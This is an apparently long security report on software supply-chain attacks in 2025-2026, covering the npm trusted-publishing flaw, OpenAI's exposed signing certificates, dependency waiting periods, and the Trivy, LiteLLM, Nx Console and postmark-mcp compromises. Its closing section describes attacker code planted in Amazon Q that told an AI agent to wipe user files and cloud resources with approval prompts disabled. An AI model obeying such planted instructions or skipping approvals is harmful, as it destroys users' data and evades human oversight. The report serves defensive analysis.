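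Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that Bloom tested the whole attack on a package of its own. GitHub permanently retires the names of some heavily used repositories, but Bloom says it counted only packages whose repository names were available. The exposed packages together have more than a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average, so most are obscure. Nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw.

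Because of the flaw, a maintainer who had set up trusted publishing and then forgotten about it was worse off in this respect than one who had never set it up.

Bloom reported the problem on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later but did not announce a fix until 2 October. A new trusted-publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the project publishes with it, and the first successful release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub told Zorz that npm is now less likely to trust a name after it has passed to a new owner. GitHub did not say whether it had added this link to configurations that had published before the change.

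At the same time, npm also began rejecting identity tokens from jobs triggered by issue comments, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). It already rejected tokens from jobs triggered by pull_request_target. The change is sensible, but it would not have stopped the TanStack attack, where the token came from the real release job.

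Bloom argues that AI agents make such flaws more dangerous because they install so many packages. In its data from dozens of organisations, agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, adds that Bloom blocked a customer's agent as it tried to install one of the packages open to takeover. There is no sign that anyone had taken over that package.

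### Trusted publishing with human approval

Going back to stored tokens because of these failures would be a mistake. The TanStack attacker could publish only while a release job was running, whereas a stolen long-lived token works until someone revokes it. GitHub still calls removing long-lived credentials from the build pipeline the most effective step a project can take against these attacks.

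TanStack complains that once a project sets up trusted publishing, nobody reviews individual releases, and any code in the job can obtain the right to publish. The OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm* recommends that maintainers of security-critical libraries publish by hand from their own computers, with a strong second login factor. This removes the build pipeline from the release process, but it is slow for large teams and makes each maintainer's computer a target.

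Staged publishing seems the better compromise, because the build job still prepares the release without a stored token, but a maintainer must approve it. If TanStack had used it in May, 84 unexpected versions from two failed builds would have waited for approval, and a maintainer would have been unlikely to approve them. The AsyncAPI releases would have been harder to judge. They came from the right job, and the change that triggered the first of them was described as a fix to the release process, so the maintainer would have had to read the code to see the problem. Since September, GitHub has let maintainers approve a staged release only after npm's malware scan has finished. But staged publishing is still optional, and users cannot turn it on for the packages they depend on.

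## OpenAI's signing certificates, exposed twice in six weeks

OpenAI's Mac software includes the ChatGPT app, the web browser Atlas, and the coding agent Codex, which comes as an app and a command-line tool (Codex CLI). OpenAI signs these programs so that macOS can confirm who made them. In spring 2026, malicious npm packages exposed the signing certificates twice, first in a build job on 31 March and then through two employees' computers in the TanStack attack of 11 May. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused a certificate, but it replaced the certificates both times.

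### A malicious Axios release in the signing job

Axios is a JavaScript library for sending web requests. On 31 March 2026, an attacker hijacked its lead maintainer's npm account and published malicious versions 1.14.1 and 0.30.4. The attacker hit both of the library's release lines within 39 minutes, Schneider notes in *Dependency cooldowns*. Each version added a dependency that installed a backdoor on Windows, macOS or Linux. The Hacker News reports that Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group. According to Datadog Security Labs, nobody discovered the malicious versions for about three hours.

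By then, a GitHub Actions job that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps had downloaded and run version 1.14.1. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that the job had access to the signing certificate and to the material for notarization, a separate check by Apple. OpenAI judged that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, partly because of when it ran relative to when the job received the certificate. OpenAI still treated the certificate as compromised, which was sensible because so many computers trust software signed with it.

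OpenAI named two causes. The job identified an action (a reusable build step) by a floating tag, a label that the action's owner can move to different code at any time. It should have used a commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the code. The job also had no waiting period for new packages.

### What a thief could do with the certificate

A thief with OpenAI's certificate and its private key could sign malware, and macOS would identify OpenAI as the developer. The thief would still have to get people to download the malware, for example from a fake website.

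Notarization makes this harder. A developer sends each app to Apple, which scans it for malware and issues a ticket if it finds none. By default, recent versions of macOS run apps from outside the App Store only if they are signed and notarized. The developer Jeff Johnson, quoted by Tsai in *The True and False Security Benefits of Mac App Notarization*, compares this to two-factor authentication, because notarizing also requires the developer's Apple account login. But OpenAI's signing job had access to notarization material as well as the certificate, so a thief might have obtained both factors at once. Apple's scan might not have stopped the thief either, since the Eclectic Light Company's *Notarization* warns that fraudulent Mac apps commonly have Apple's approval.

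Apple's *Notarizing macOS Software Before Distribution* explains that the company keeps an audit trail of the software distributed under each developer's key and can revoke the notarization tickets of unauthorised versions. OpenAI checked every notarization under the old certificate, found nothing unexpected, and arranged for Apple to refuse new ones. After that, macOS would block a fake app newly signed with that certificate unless the user overrode the warning.

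Criminals can also fool people without using a signing certificate. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Some Mac users think they're installing OpenAI Codex* described fake Codex pages that tricked Mac users into installing a password stealer by pasting commands into the Terminal.

### Why revocation took a month

When a certificate is revoked, macOS no longer lets users install or launch any app signed with it, including genuine ones, according to Apple's *Developer ID*. Immediate revocation would therefore have disabled the apps of every OpenAI user who had not yet updated. OpenAI instead released new versions under a new certificate, announced the problem on 10 April and set the revocation for 8 May. It promised to revoke the old certificate sooner if it saw any misuse.

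Some people still had outdated copies of ChatGPT, Codex or Atlas after four weeks. In May, macOS began warning them that the app contained malware and moved it to the Trash. heise's *Alleged malware* reports that the warning sometimes appeared by itself after a restart, and AppleInsider's *If your Mac is saying the ChatGPT app is malware* found complaints from users worldwide. If OpenAI had revoked the certificate in April, many more people would have seen this false alarm. The delay was reasonable because the block on notarization already covered most of the risk.

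Revocation can also be slow because software keeps separate lists of what to trust. After certificates from the company eMudhra were compromised in autumn 2026, Apple blocked them for most Mac software in late October. The block did not reach command-line tools with their own list until 9 November on recent systems and 20 November on older ones, according to hoakley's *Compromised eMudhra certificates, an update* (2026).

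### The second exposure

The TanStack attack came three days after OpenAI's first revocation date. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that malware on two employee devices gained access to some internal code repositories and stole "limited credential material". The repositories held signing certificates for OpenAI's products on Windows, macOS and iOS, and OpenAI lists its Android signing keys as affected too. OpenAI does not say whether the attackers took any of these certificates or keys.

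OpenAI replaced the certificates and again blocked new notarizations under the old ones. It scheduled the macOS revocation for 12 June, 30 days after the announcement, so Mac users had to update a second time.

After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun phasing in waiting periods for new packages and software that checks their provenance. The two devices had not yet received these settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. The waiting period, not the provenance check, would have prevented it, because the TanStack packages had valid provenance.

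A phased rollout is normal in a large company, but until it is finished, one unprotected laptop can expose whatever its owner can reach. A company can close this gap faster by putting the rule in a proxy that all its computers use to download packages. Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, describes a proxy that holds back npm and PyPI releases for seven days. It refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days, and all those Jurković checked were ordinary releases of popular tools. Such refusals cause little disruption, since developers can usually work with last week's version.

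A waiting period leaves signing keys stored where employees' computers can read them. A company can keep the key in a separate service that signs files on request without releasing the key. Malware in a build job could still use the service to sign files, but it could not steal the key and use it for months.

### Version pinning

Pins and lockfiles keep out a malicious release only until someone updates them. William Woodruff, who argued for waiting periods in November 2025, therefore sees such periods as an addition to lockfiles that keeps very new versions out of each update.

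Build actions should be pinned to a commit hash, because an attacker can replace the code behind a tag. Schneider points out that this happened to the security scanner Trivy in March 2026. A project pinned to the old hash would have kept the old code, but a rule based on the age of a version number could miss the replacement. A pinned action may still download new packages when it runs, so OpenAI was right to fix both of its mistakes.

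### How a waiting period works

With a waiting period, a package manager ignores releases younger than a set age and installs the newest one that is old enough. In pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, the setting is minimumReleaseAge and is measured in minutes, so 1440 means one day. Users can exempt packages by name, according to pnpm's release notes. *Dependency cooldowns in rust* (ekse, 2026) shows that in Cargo, Rust's package manager, the wait also covers indirect dependencies. The update tool Renovate times each release separately, so a project's daily releases don't restart the wait for earlier ones (Renovate's *Minimum Release Age*).

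A waiting period for new releases needs a publication date that an attacker can't change. Composer, the package manager for PHP, did not get a waiting period until version 2.11 in October 2026. *Composer 2.11 Cooldown Policy* (Shocm, 2026) explains that the date in Composer's package data could come from the publisher, so an attacker could have backdated a malicious release to avoid the wait.

### How many attacks a wait would have stopped

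*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, reconstructing 12 attacks on npm and PyPI packages between 2018 and 2026. In each, the attacker used a maintainer's stolen account or publishing token. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours and, where the removal time is known, never longer than 2.5 days.

Santos-Grueiro also examined 4,229 malicious versions of established npm packages and counted how many had a public security advisory within one, seven and 30 days. The figures below for three and 14 days follow from the study's other results.

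| Length of wait | Malicious releases kept out, of 41 in the reconstructed attacks | Share of 4,229 malicious npm versions with an advisory by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 | 76% |
| 3 days | 40 | 76% to 83% |
| 7 days | 40 | 83% |
| 14 days | 40 | 83% to 90% |
| 30 days | 40 | 90% |

Most of the reconstructed attacks are famous, which probably makes waiting look more effective than it is. The larger sample probably makes it look less effective than it is, because an advisory often appears after the registry has removed the package. Both samples omit undiscovered attacks, so neither gives the share of all attacks that waiting would stop.

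Other reviews broadly agree. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that Woodruff examined ten attacks, and in eight of them the malicious release was available for less than a week. Tassio (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Kansas, combined detection times from GitHub's advisory database with download figures and recommends waiting eight days. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* justifies a three-day wait with a review of 21 incidents. It says a wait could have filtered out most of them, but does not say how many a three-day wait would have caught.

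Waiting one day brings most of the benefit, and even 12 hours would have kept out the malicious Axios versions, according to Datadog. A week still seems a better general setting, because the larger sample shows some gain after the first day and few routine updates are urgent. There is little evidence for waiting two weeks.

Waiting also worked much better than checking provenance in these attacks. pnpm has an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker proof of origin than an earlier one. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, this rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, including both Axios versions, and a one-day wait alone would have kept out 12 of those 17. The attackers could also have bypassed the rule for 15 of the 17 by adding provenance of their own, but this would not have shortened the wait.

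### Settings in current tools

pnpm and Yarn, another JavaScript package manager, introduced the setting in September 2025, according to Willison (2026). By September 2026 it had also reached npm and the main package managers for Ruby and Elixir, among others (Nesbitt, *Package Manager Trends*, 2026). The defaults vary.

| Tool | Wait unless the user changes it | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Dependabot | Three days, since July 2026 | Covers only the updates that Dependabot proposes |
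| pnpm 11 and later | One day | Installs a newer release if no matching version is old enough |
| Cargo, from Rust 1.100 | None | Older versions of Cargo ignore the setting and show a warning |
| Composer 2.11 | None | Older versions lack the feature |

pnpm's exception matters because an attacker may publish the only version that satisfies a project's requirements. Users can remove the exception by setting the wait themselves, even to the same one day, since pnpm then enforces it strictly.

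Few projects set a waiting period for updates before Dependabot had a default one. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories using Dependabot had adopted one by the end of April 2026. Seven days was the most common choice. One further project had misspelled the setting's name, so it had no waiting period even though its configuration file appeared to contain one.

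Such mistakes are easy to miss because the tool goes on installing packages as usual. Nesbitt mentions that in the attack on Nx, a set of build tools, an old version of pnpm ignored the setting. npm 12 and pnpm 12 now stop with an error when they find an unrecognised setting, but this check can't catch a valid number in the wrong unit. Holloran warns in *Dependency Cooldowns* that the JavaScript tools use different units. Bun counts in seconds, so 1440, which is a day in pnpm, is 24 minutes in Bun. A team can test the setting by trying to install a package published that morning.

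### Late fixes, dormant malware and free-riding

A waiting period also delays security fixes, which users need most after a flaw is disclosed, because disclosure tells attackers about it too. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between the release of the first vulnerable version and public disclosure of the flaw, but that long gap is a poor reason to delay the fix further once attackers know about the flaw.

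It is better to exempt security fixes from the wait. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) confirms that Dependabot still proposes security updates immediately. Renovate and Hex, the Elixir package manager, can also lift the wait when there is a relevant advisory. For other tools, Socket suggests that users temporarily set the wait to zero when they need an urgent patch.

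It is safer to exempt one exact version of a package than the whole package. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of pnpm's provenance rule, which blocked a genuine Axios release, 0.30.3, that the maintainers had published by hand. A user who then exempted all of Axios would also have let in the attacker's 0.30.4. Exempting a whole package from a waiting period carries the same risk.

Attackers could also make their malware lie dormant until the wait is over, and Datadog expects patient attackers to try this. It would defeat a defender who relies on seeing the malware act, but scanners that read the code can still find it on the first day. If the attacker is using a stolen account, dormancy also gives the real maintainer more time to notice an unfamiliar release.

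Waiting is much weaker against a well-hidden backdoor. The attacker behind the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, first spent a long time gaining the maintainer's trust, and another week would have added little to that. In Santos-Grueiro's larger sample, a tenth of the malicious versions still had no advisory after 30 days. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against dormant backdoors or sabotage by maintainers. It says the same of compromised build systems, which seems too pessimistic given how quickly researchers found the TanStack releases.

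Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait are using everyone else as unpaid testers. If no one notices an attack until it harms the first users, a cooldown only moves the harm to people who haven't configured one, and it would stop working if everyone waited. Woodruff replied in a Lobsters forum discussion of the essay that scanning companies, rather than victims, had detected the recent attacks. Endor Labs' quick detection of the malicious agent-framework releases supports this. Scanning companies also have a commercial reason to keep looking, because finding an attack is good publicity.

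The forum user quad argues for releasing each update to users in stages in *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*. That would spread the risk more evenly, but some people would still receive a malicious release before anyone had examined it. It makes more sense for everyone to wait while scanners check the release.

Paterson is right that the rule depends on other people detecting attacks, so it is only as good as the scrutiny new releases receive. Waiting a week is well worth it for popular npm and PyPI packages, which get a lot of scrutiny, but it may reveal nothing about an obscure skill that no one examines. The operator of a remote MCP server can also change it without publishing a release, so the user has no update to delay.

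## Breaches at trusted vendors, from Trivy to Nx Console

Trivy is an open-source scanner for known software vulnerabilities that many projects run in their build pipelines, often on every code change. In March 2026, attackers took over Trivy's official releases and used them to steal credentials from the projects that ran it. One of those projects was LiteLLM, a library that lets agents call models from many AI companies, and within days its releases on PyPI contained malware too. In May, a malicious update to the VS Code extension Nx Console led to the theft of about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. The victims had chosen well-known tools from reputable makers, and the malware reached them as an ordinary update.

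### The two break-ins at Aqua Security

Aqua Security, the security company that makes Trivy, reports in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that an attacker exploited a misconfigured build job in late February and took a powerful access token. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones still worked. According to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in Docker's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the replacement took a few days and Aqua did not revoke everything at once. The attacker could have used a token that was still valid to read the new secrets as Aqua created them. A project in this position should revoke every old credential before issuing any new ones, even though its releases will stop in the meantime.

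On 19 March the attacker returned and used Aqua's automated account, aqua-bot, to start Trivy's genuine release job and publish a malicious version, 0.69.4. The attacker also pointed existing version tags to malicious code: 76 of the 77 tags of trivy-action, the build step that runs Trivy on GitHub, and all seven tags of setup-trivy, the step that installs it. A project that had used one of those tags for a year therefore received malicious code without changing its own configuration.

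Each malicious change to trivy-action copied the author, date and description of the original, so the project's history looked normal at a glance. But the copies lacked the GitHub signature that the originals had, and some were dated 2021 or 2022 even though they came directly after a change from March 2026.

| Malicious component | First available (UTC) | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| trivy-action, 76 tags | 19 March, 17:43 | About 12 hours |
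| setup-trivy, 7 tags | 19 March, 17:43 | About 4 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 | About 3 hours |
| Trivy images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 on Docker Hub | 22 March, 15:43 | About 10 hours |

Aqua says it contained the attack by about 20:38 on 19 March, but its own list of exposure times shows that trivy-action remained malicious for nine more hours. The attacker still had access on 22 March, when the two malicious images appeared on Docker Hub, a public store of ready-to-run software. That evening, some of Aqua's internal repositories became public.

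Most users who had pinned trivy-action to a commit hash were safe. The exceptions had pinned it to a commit from before 9 April 2025. Those commits still called setup-trivy by a movable tag, so a safe copy of trivy-action fetched a malicious copy of setup-trivy.

People who installed Trivy through the official formula in Homebrew, a package manager popular on Macs, were also unaffected. Homebrew builds the program from source, and the malicious code was never in Trivy's main branch. Aqua's paid products were safe because Aqua adds new open-source releases to them only after a delay and a review.

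Signatures gave less protection. The genuine release job built Trivy 0.69.4, and the advisory's list of malicious container images includes a signature for it. The advisory's instructions for users of an older version therefore include checking when the signature was made, as well as whether it is valid.

### Why regular scanning raised the risk

The malicious trivy-action stole credentials before running the real scan, so the job finished normally and produced the expected report. On GitHub's build machines, it took secrets from the memory of the running job. On machines customers operated themselves, it searched more than 50 file locations for cloud keys, passwords and tokens.

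Projects that scanned more often were more exposed, unless they had pinned the scanner's version. A busy project that scanned every change would probably have run the malicious version during those 12 hours, while one that scanned once a month would probably have avoided it.

Trend Micro points out that security tools in a build pipeline have the same access as the tools that deploy the software. The security tools rarely need that much access. A vulnerability scanner has to read the code and download a list of known flaws, and neither task requires permission to publish a release.

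### From Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM ran Trivy to check its own code. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blame three features of the build pipeline. All steps shared one environment, that environment contained long-lived publishing tokens, and LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version. The malicious version of Trivy could therefore read a token that only the release step needed.

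The attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 at 10:52. The last malicious Trivy image had disappeared about 33 hours earlier. Unless LiteLLM's pipeline was using a leftover copy, the attacker had held the token for more than a day, and LiteLLM could have stopped the attack by replacing its secrets during that time. Aqua's first post, on 22 March, told anyone who might have run a malicious version to replace their secrets immediately.

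Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts it at about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* at 46. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes, which is much more likely. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reports that a company engineer downloaded 1.82.8 from PyPI at 11:58, half an hour after its supposed removal.

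PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in that time. It estimates that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version rather than a pinned one. There were probably fewer victims than downloads, because a single build server can download a package many times. The malicious code in version 1.82.7 also ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. LiteLLM pins the dependencies of its official Docker image, so people who used that image were unaffected.

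Many people would have received LiteLLM as a dependency of other software. FutureSearch found 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on it directly, and 88% of them would have allowed the malicious versions to be installed. The engineer who discovered the attack got LiteLLM this way when the editor Cursor started an MCP server that depended on it and downloaded version 1.82.8 six minutes after it appeared.

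The malware had a bug that made it start endless copies of itself, and about 11,000 processes brought the engineer's laptop to a halt. The engineer asked Claude Code to investigate. It first diagnosed a runaway Claude Code session, but after further prompting it found the malicious file, 27 minutes into the investigation. The engineer alerted PyPI at 11:58, 79 minutes after the first upload. PyPI received its first report at the same time. Without the bug, the discovery could have taken much longer.

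PyPI took another 72 minutes to quarantine the package. Meanwhile, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the project owner's account closed the public report on GitHub as "not planned", and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attackers controlled the account. If so, a vendor's own pages are an unreliable source of warnings during an attack.

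FutureSearch argues that trusted publishing would have prevented the attack. Trusted publishing would have removed the token that the scanner stole, but LiteLLM was using CircleCI, which is not one of the four build services that PyPI lists as supporting it. LiteLLM has since begun moving its releases to GitHub so that it can use trusted publishing. Even then, a malicious scanner inside the release job could steal the short-lived credential, as the TanStack attacker did, so LiteLLM also needs to keep the scanner out of that job.

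After LiteLLM, the campaign reached telnyx, a Python library for telephone services, on 27 March. The malicious versions stayed on PyPI for three hours and 42 minutes. According to Datadog Security Labs, the campaign had by then also spread through npm and Checkmarx, another security company. On 23 March, attackers had compromised the GitHub build step for KICS, Checkmarx's scanner for configuration files.

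### Eighteen minutes of Nx Console

The Nx Console extension brings the Nx build tools into VS Code. *Nx Console VS Code Extension Compromised* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that it had more than 2.2 million installs. Nx's *Postmortem* (Hsu, 2026) traces the extension's compromise to the TanStack attack of 11 May.

That evening, an Nx contributor working in another organisation's repository installed a malicious TanStack package 77 minutes after its release. The repository was set to wait seven days before installing new releases, but its old version of pnpm ignored the setting. The malware stole the contributor's GitHub command-line token and used it on GitHub within 74 seconds.

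The attacker then pushed a build job designed to steal the Nx organisation's secrets, naming it CodeQL Analysis after GitHub's code scanner, probably to make it look routine. The attacker also deleted records of build runs in several repositories. The audit log recorded this activity, but nobody was monitoring it. When news of the TanStack attack broke, Nx found nothing wrong in its internal repositories and did not realise that a contributor's laptop had been infected elsewhere.

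On 18 May at 12:30 UTC, the attacker published Nx Console 18.95.0 under the contributor's name. Nx required a second person to approve releases from its main repositories, but not from this one. The upload passed Microsoft's automated checks, which included a basic malware scan. Open VSX, a separate registry of editor extensions, also released it after a three-minute scan.

Microsoft's marketplace emails publishers after every upload. A maintainer who was not expecting a release read the email at 12:36 and withdrew the extension, which was gone by 12:48. Open VSX sends no such email, and the maintainer did not think to check that registry until afterwards, so the malicious version stayed there for 36 minutes.

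It is unclear how many people received it. Microsoft counted 28 installs, while Nx recorded about 6,000 activations in its usage data. Activations and installs are different measures, but the gap is so large that Microsoft's figure may well leave out automatic updates, a possibility Nx also raises.

One of the affected devices belonged to a GitHub employee. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) attributes the compromise to a "poisoned VS Code extension" without naming it, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) identifies it as Nx Console 18.95.0. GitHub considers the attackers' claim of about 3,800 stolen repositories broadly consistent with its findings. It had no evidence that the attackers reached customers' own repositories, though some of the internal repositories contained excerpts from support conversations. Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious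 'Nx Console' VS Code Extension* reports an alleged asking price of $95,000 for the stolen repositories.

GitHub began replacing its most important secrets the same day. On 26 May it announced a new signing key for Enterprise Server, the edition of GitHub that customers run themselves. Customers' administrators had to install the matching public key by hand, or future updates would fail.

Security Boulevard (2026) reports that the malware disguised its start-up command as routine MCP setup and searched for Claude Code's configuration files. It fetched its main program from a change the attacker had planted in Nx's official GitHub repository. A list of permitted network addresses would not have blocked that download if the list included GitHub, as most developers' lists would.

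OpenAI and Grafana Labs both attribute their breaches to the TanStack packages, and The Hacker News (2026) also lists them as TanStack victims. Some reports blame Nx Console instead, an easy mistake because the Nx breach itself began with TanStack.

### What a publisher badge certifies

Nx Console had a verified-publisher badge. Microsoft gives this badge to publishers that have proved they control a web domain and have had an extension in its marketplace for at least six months. The badge helps users avoid impostors, such as a copy of Nx Console under a similar name. But it applies to the publisher rather than to individual releases, so it didn't help users judge whether version 18.95.0 was safe.

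A company's approval of a vendor has a similar weakness. A security team might review Nx's practices and test one version of the extension, but if updates are automatic, the approval in effect covers every later version. The team is also trusting people it has never heard of. GitHub's employee relied on Nx, Nx relied on a contributor's laptop, and the contributor relied on TanStack's build pipeline. GitHub could hardly have found the weakness in that pipeline by assessing Nx, although part of the weakness was in GitHub's own build service.

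Attackers can also use access left over from past working relationships. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reports that someone used a token linked to the TanStack attack to copy about 170 private repositories from CrowdSec, a security vendor. The token came from a former employee's account, which had apparently kept its access.

### Which link each remedy would have cut

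| Remedy | Link it would have cut | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke all old credentials before issuing new ones | First Aqua break-in to malicious Trivy releases | Releases stop during the replacement |
| Use fixed versions of build tools | Trivy to LiteLLM | A pinned tool may fetch other tools that are not pinned |
| Give each job separate credentials and its own environment | Trivy to LiteLLM | A malicious tool can still steal what its own job holds |
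| Keep secrets out of scanning jobs | Trivy to LiteLLM | A malicious scanner can still read private code |
| Keep developers' GitHub tokens in a password manager | TanStack to Nx | Malware may be able to read an unlocked session |
| Require a second person to approve each release | Nx contributor to Nx Console | The second person has to look at the release |
| Turn off automatic extension updates | Nx Console to GitHub | Security fixes also arrive later |

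Keeping secrets out of scanning jobs seems the best remedy for Trivy's users, because it works even if nobody knows that the scanner is malicious. It also has little downside, since the scanner doesn't need those secrets. LiteLLM is now separating its unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing into four isolated environments.

Trivy downloads its vulnerability list separately from the program, so a copy pinned to an old version can still check for new flaws.

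The Canadian Centre recommends turning off automatic extension updates in high-security environments and allowing only approved developer tools. The list would need to specify versions. Nx Console was a popular extension from a verified publisher, and a list that approved it by name alone would have allowed version 18.95.0.

Nx now requires a second person to approve each release, and it monitors its audit log for events such as deleted build records. Nx believes this monitoring would have prevented the attack. That is plausible, because the first deletions came a week before the malicious release, but someone would have had to recognise them as suspicious and revoke the contributor's access.

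A company that buys more security software in response to these attacks should treat that software as another dependency. A program that monitors a whole machine may need even broader access than Trivy had, and it arrives through the same kind of update. The company should therefore monitor it with a separate system. The malicious Trivy sent stolen credentials to a misspelt version of Aqua's web address. The scan report did not show this, but a separate log of the build machine's network traffic would have recorded the connection.

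## The postmark-mcp update and the limits of code review

Companies use Postmark to send automated emails such as password resets and invoices. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, wrote an MCP server that lets AI agents send email through the service, and published the code on GitHub. In September 2025 someone else copied that code, published it on npm as postmark-mcp, and two days later added a line that sent a hidden copy of outgoing emails to an outside address. The attacker owned the npm package, so they didn't need to steal an account or break into a build pipeline.

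### Ten days on npm

An npm user called phanpak published version 1.0.0 of postmark-mcp on 15 September, according to Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails*. Versions up to 1.0.15 were clean. The Hacker News dates the first malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September, and the last version, 1.0.18, appeared the same day. By 25 September, when the security company Koi published its findings, the package had disappeared from npm.

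Snyk's dates show that all the clean versions came out within about two days, although Koi describes a tool that had worked well for months before it turned malicious. Two days is too short to earn much of a reputation, so the name probably did more to reassure people. Postmark had never published its server on npm, so the name was free, and anyone who searched npm for it would have found a working copy of Postmark's server. The publisher also looked ordinary, with 31 other packages and a GitHub profile that, according to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025), seems to belong to a real developer.

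Koi sells software that vets packages before a company's staff can install them. Its risk engine, which looks for changes in what a package does, flagged version 1.0.16. Koi's researchers then read the code and found the line. Koi says the engine caught the change as soon as it appeared, but the public warning came eight days after the release. When Koi asked the developer for an explanation, he or she deleted the package without replying. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, followed on 26 September.

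A seven-day waiting period might not have been enough here. It would have allowed installation of version 1.0.16 from 24 September, a day before the warning, unless the developer had deleted the package by then. A two-week wait would have kept out every version. This suggests a longer wait for obscure components, which fewer people examine, but one case is little reason to wait two weeks for everything.

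Deleting the package didn't affect copies that people had already installed. Those went on copying emails until their users removed them.

### The estimate of stolen emails

Koi estimated that the attacker received 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 weekly downloads, assumed that 20% were in active use, counted those as 300 separate organisations, and assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Only the download figure is a measurement, and Koi calls the result a "guestimate".

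The estimate is probably too high. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads over the package's whole life, some of them of clean versions, and one organisation can download a package many times. Also, in the code of version 1.0.18, which Snyk reproduces, only one of the two sending tools adds the hidden copy: the one for ordinary messages, not the one for templates. Semgrep notes that Postmark uses templates by default, so an agent that sent password resets with the template tool would not have leaked them.

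Neither Koi nor Postmark gives a count of stolen emails or names a victim. The harm to an individual user could still have been serious, since a single password-reset email may be enough to take over an account.

### Why the line was hard to judge

A company that reviewed postmark-mcp on 16 September would have found clean code, however thorough the review, and approved the package. Its best chance of rejecting the package was to notice that the publisher was not ActiveCampaign. Unless the company then pinned the exact version, its next installation could have brought in the malicious version, just as Cursor fetched the newest LiteLLM when it started an MCP server.

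Even a reviewer who read version 1.0.16 might have let the line pass. Blind copying is a standard email function with legitimate uses, such as archiving a company's correspondence. The line was in plain view and needed no new permissions, because the server already sent email. Whether the copy was theft depended on who owned the address and whether the user had agreed, and neither a reviewer nor an automated screening tool could determine that from the code.

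Still, the attacker had written a fixed email address into the code, whereas a legitimate archiving feature would let users choose their own. Snyk found almost no other difference between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18, so someone who compared the two would have had a good chance of questioning the line. Someone who read the whole file would have reached it only at line 231.

The agent had no sign of the blind copy, because the tool's description listed no field for one and its confirmation message gave only the visible recipient and the subject. Monitoring the user's computer would not have helped either, since Postmark's own servers sent the copy. But the extra recipient would have appeared in the customer's email logs, where both Koi and Snyk tell users to look for it. An automatic alert for recipients that the agent had not chosen could have caught the first stolen email.

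### A destructive instruction in Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant whose VS Code extension had nearly a million installs, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*. On 17 July 2025, Amazon released version 1.84.0 of the extension, which contained an attacker's code. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* quotes the code's instruction for an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The code was meant to pass this instruction to Amazon's command-line agent with approval prompts switched off.

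AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the attack to a GitHub token with excessive permissions. The attacker used the token to commit the malicious code to the extension's repository, and the next release automatically included it. According to a second bulletin (AWS, 2025), the token leaked through CodeBuild, Amazon's build service, which could automatically run code from an outsider's pull request. That code could read the token from the build machine's memory. The TanStack attacker later exploited a similar weakness.

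The hacker told 404 Media a simpler story, in which they submitted a pull request and were given administrator credentials. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* found no activity in public GitHub records by the hacker's known account in June, when this supposedly happened. The hacker may have used another account, and the pull request may have been the one that extracted the token. Nothing in AWS's description of the incident suggests that a reviewer approved the malicious code.

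The code was in the public repository for four days before the release. The attacker had set it up to enter only production builds, so Amazon's tests ran without it. Amazon removed it from the repository about 27 hours after the release and published a clean version, 1.85.0, a few hours later. Zenity Labs found that three people reviewed the removal, which was unusual for the project.

AWS published its first bulletin on 23 July, the day 404 Media broke the story and four days after the clean version appeared. Users who had turned off automatic updates could therefore have kept the malicious version for days without knowing they needed to replace it.

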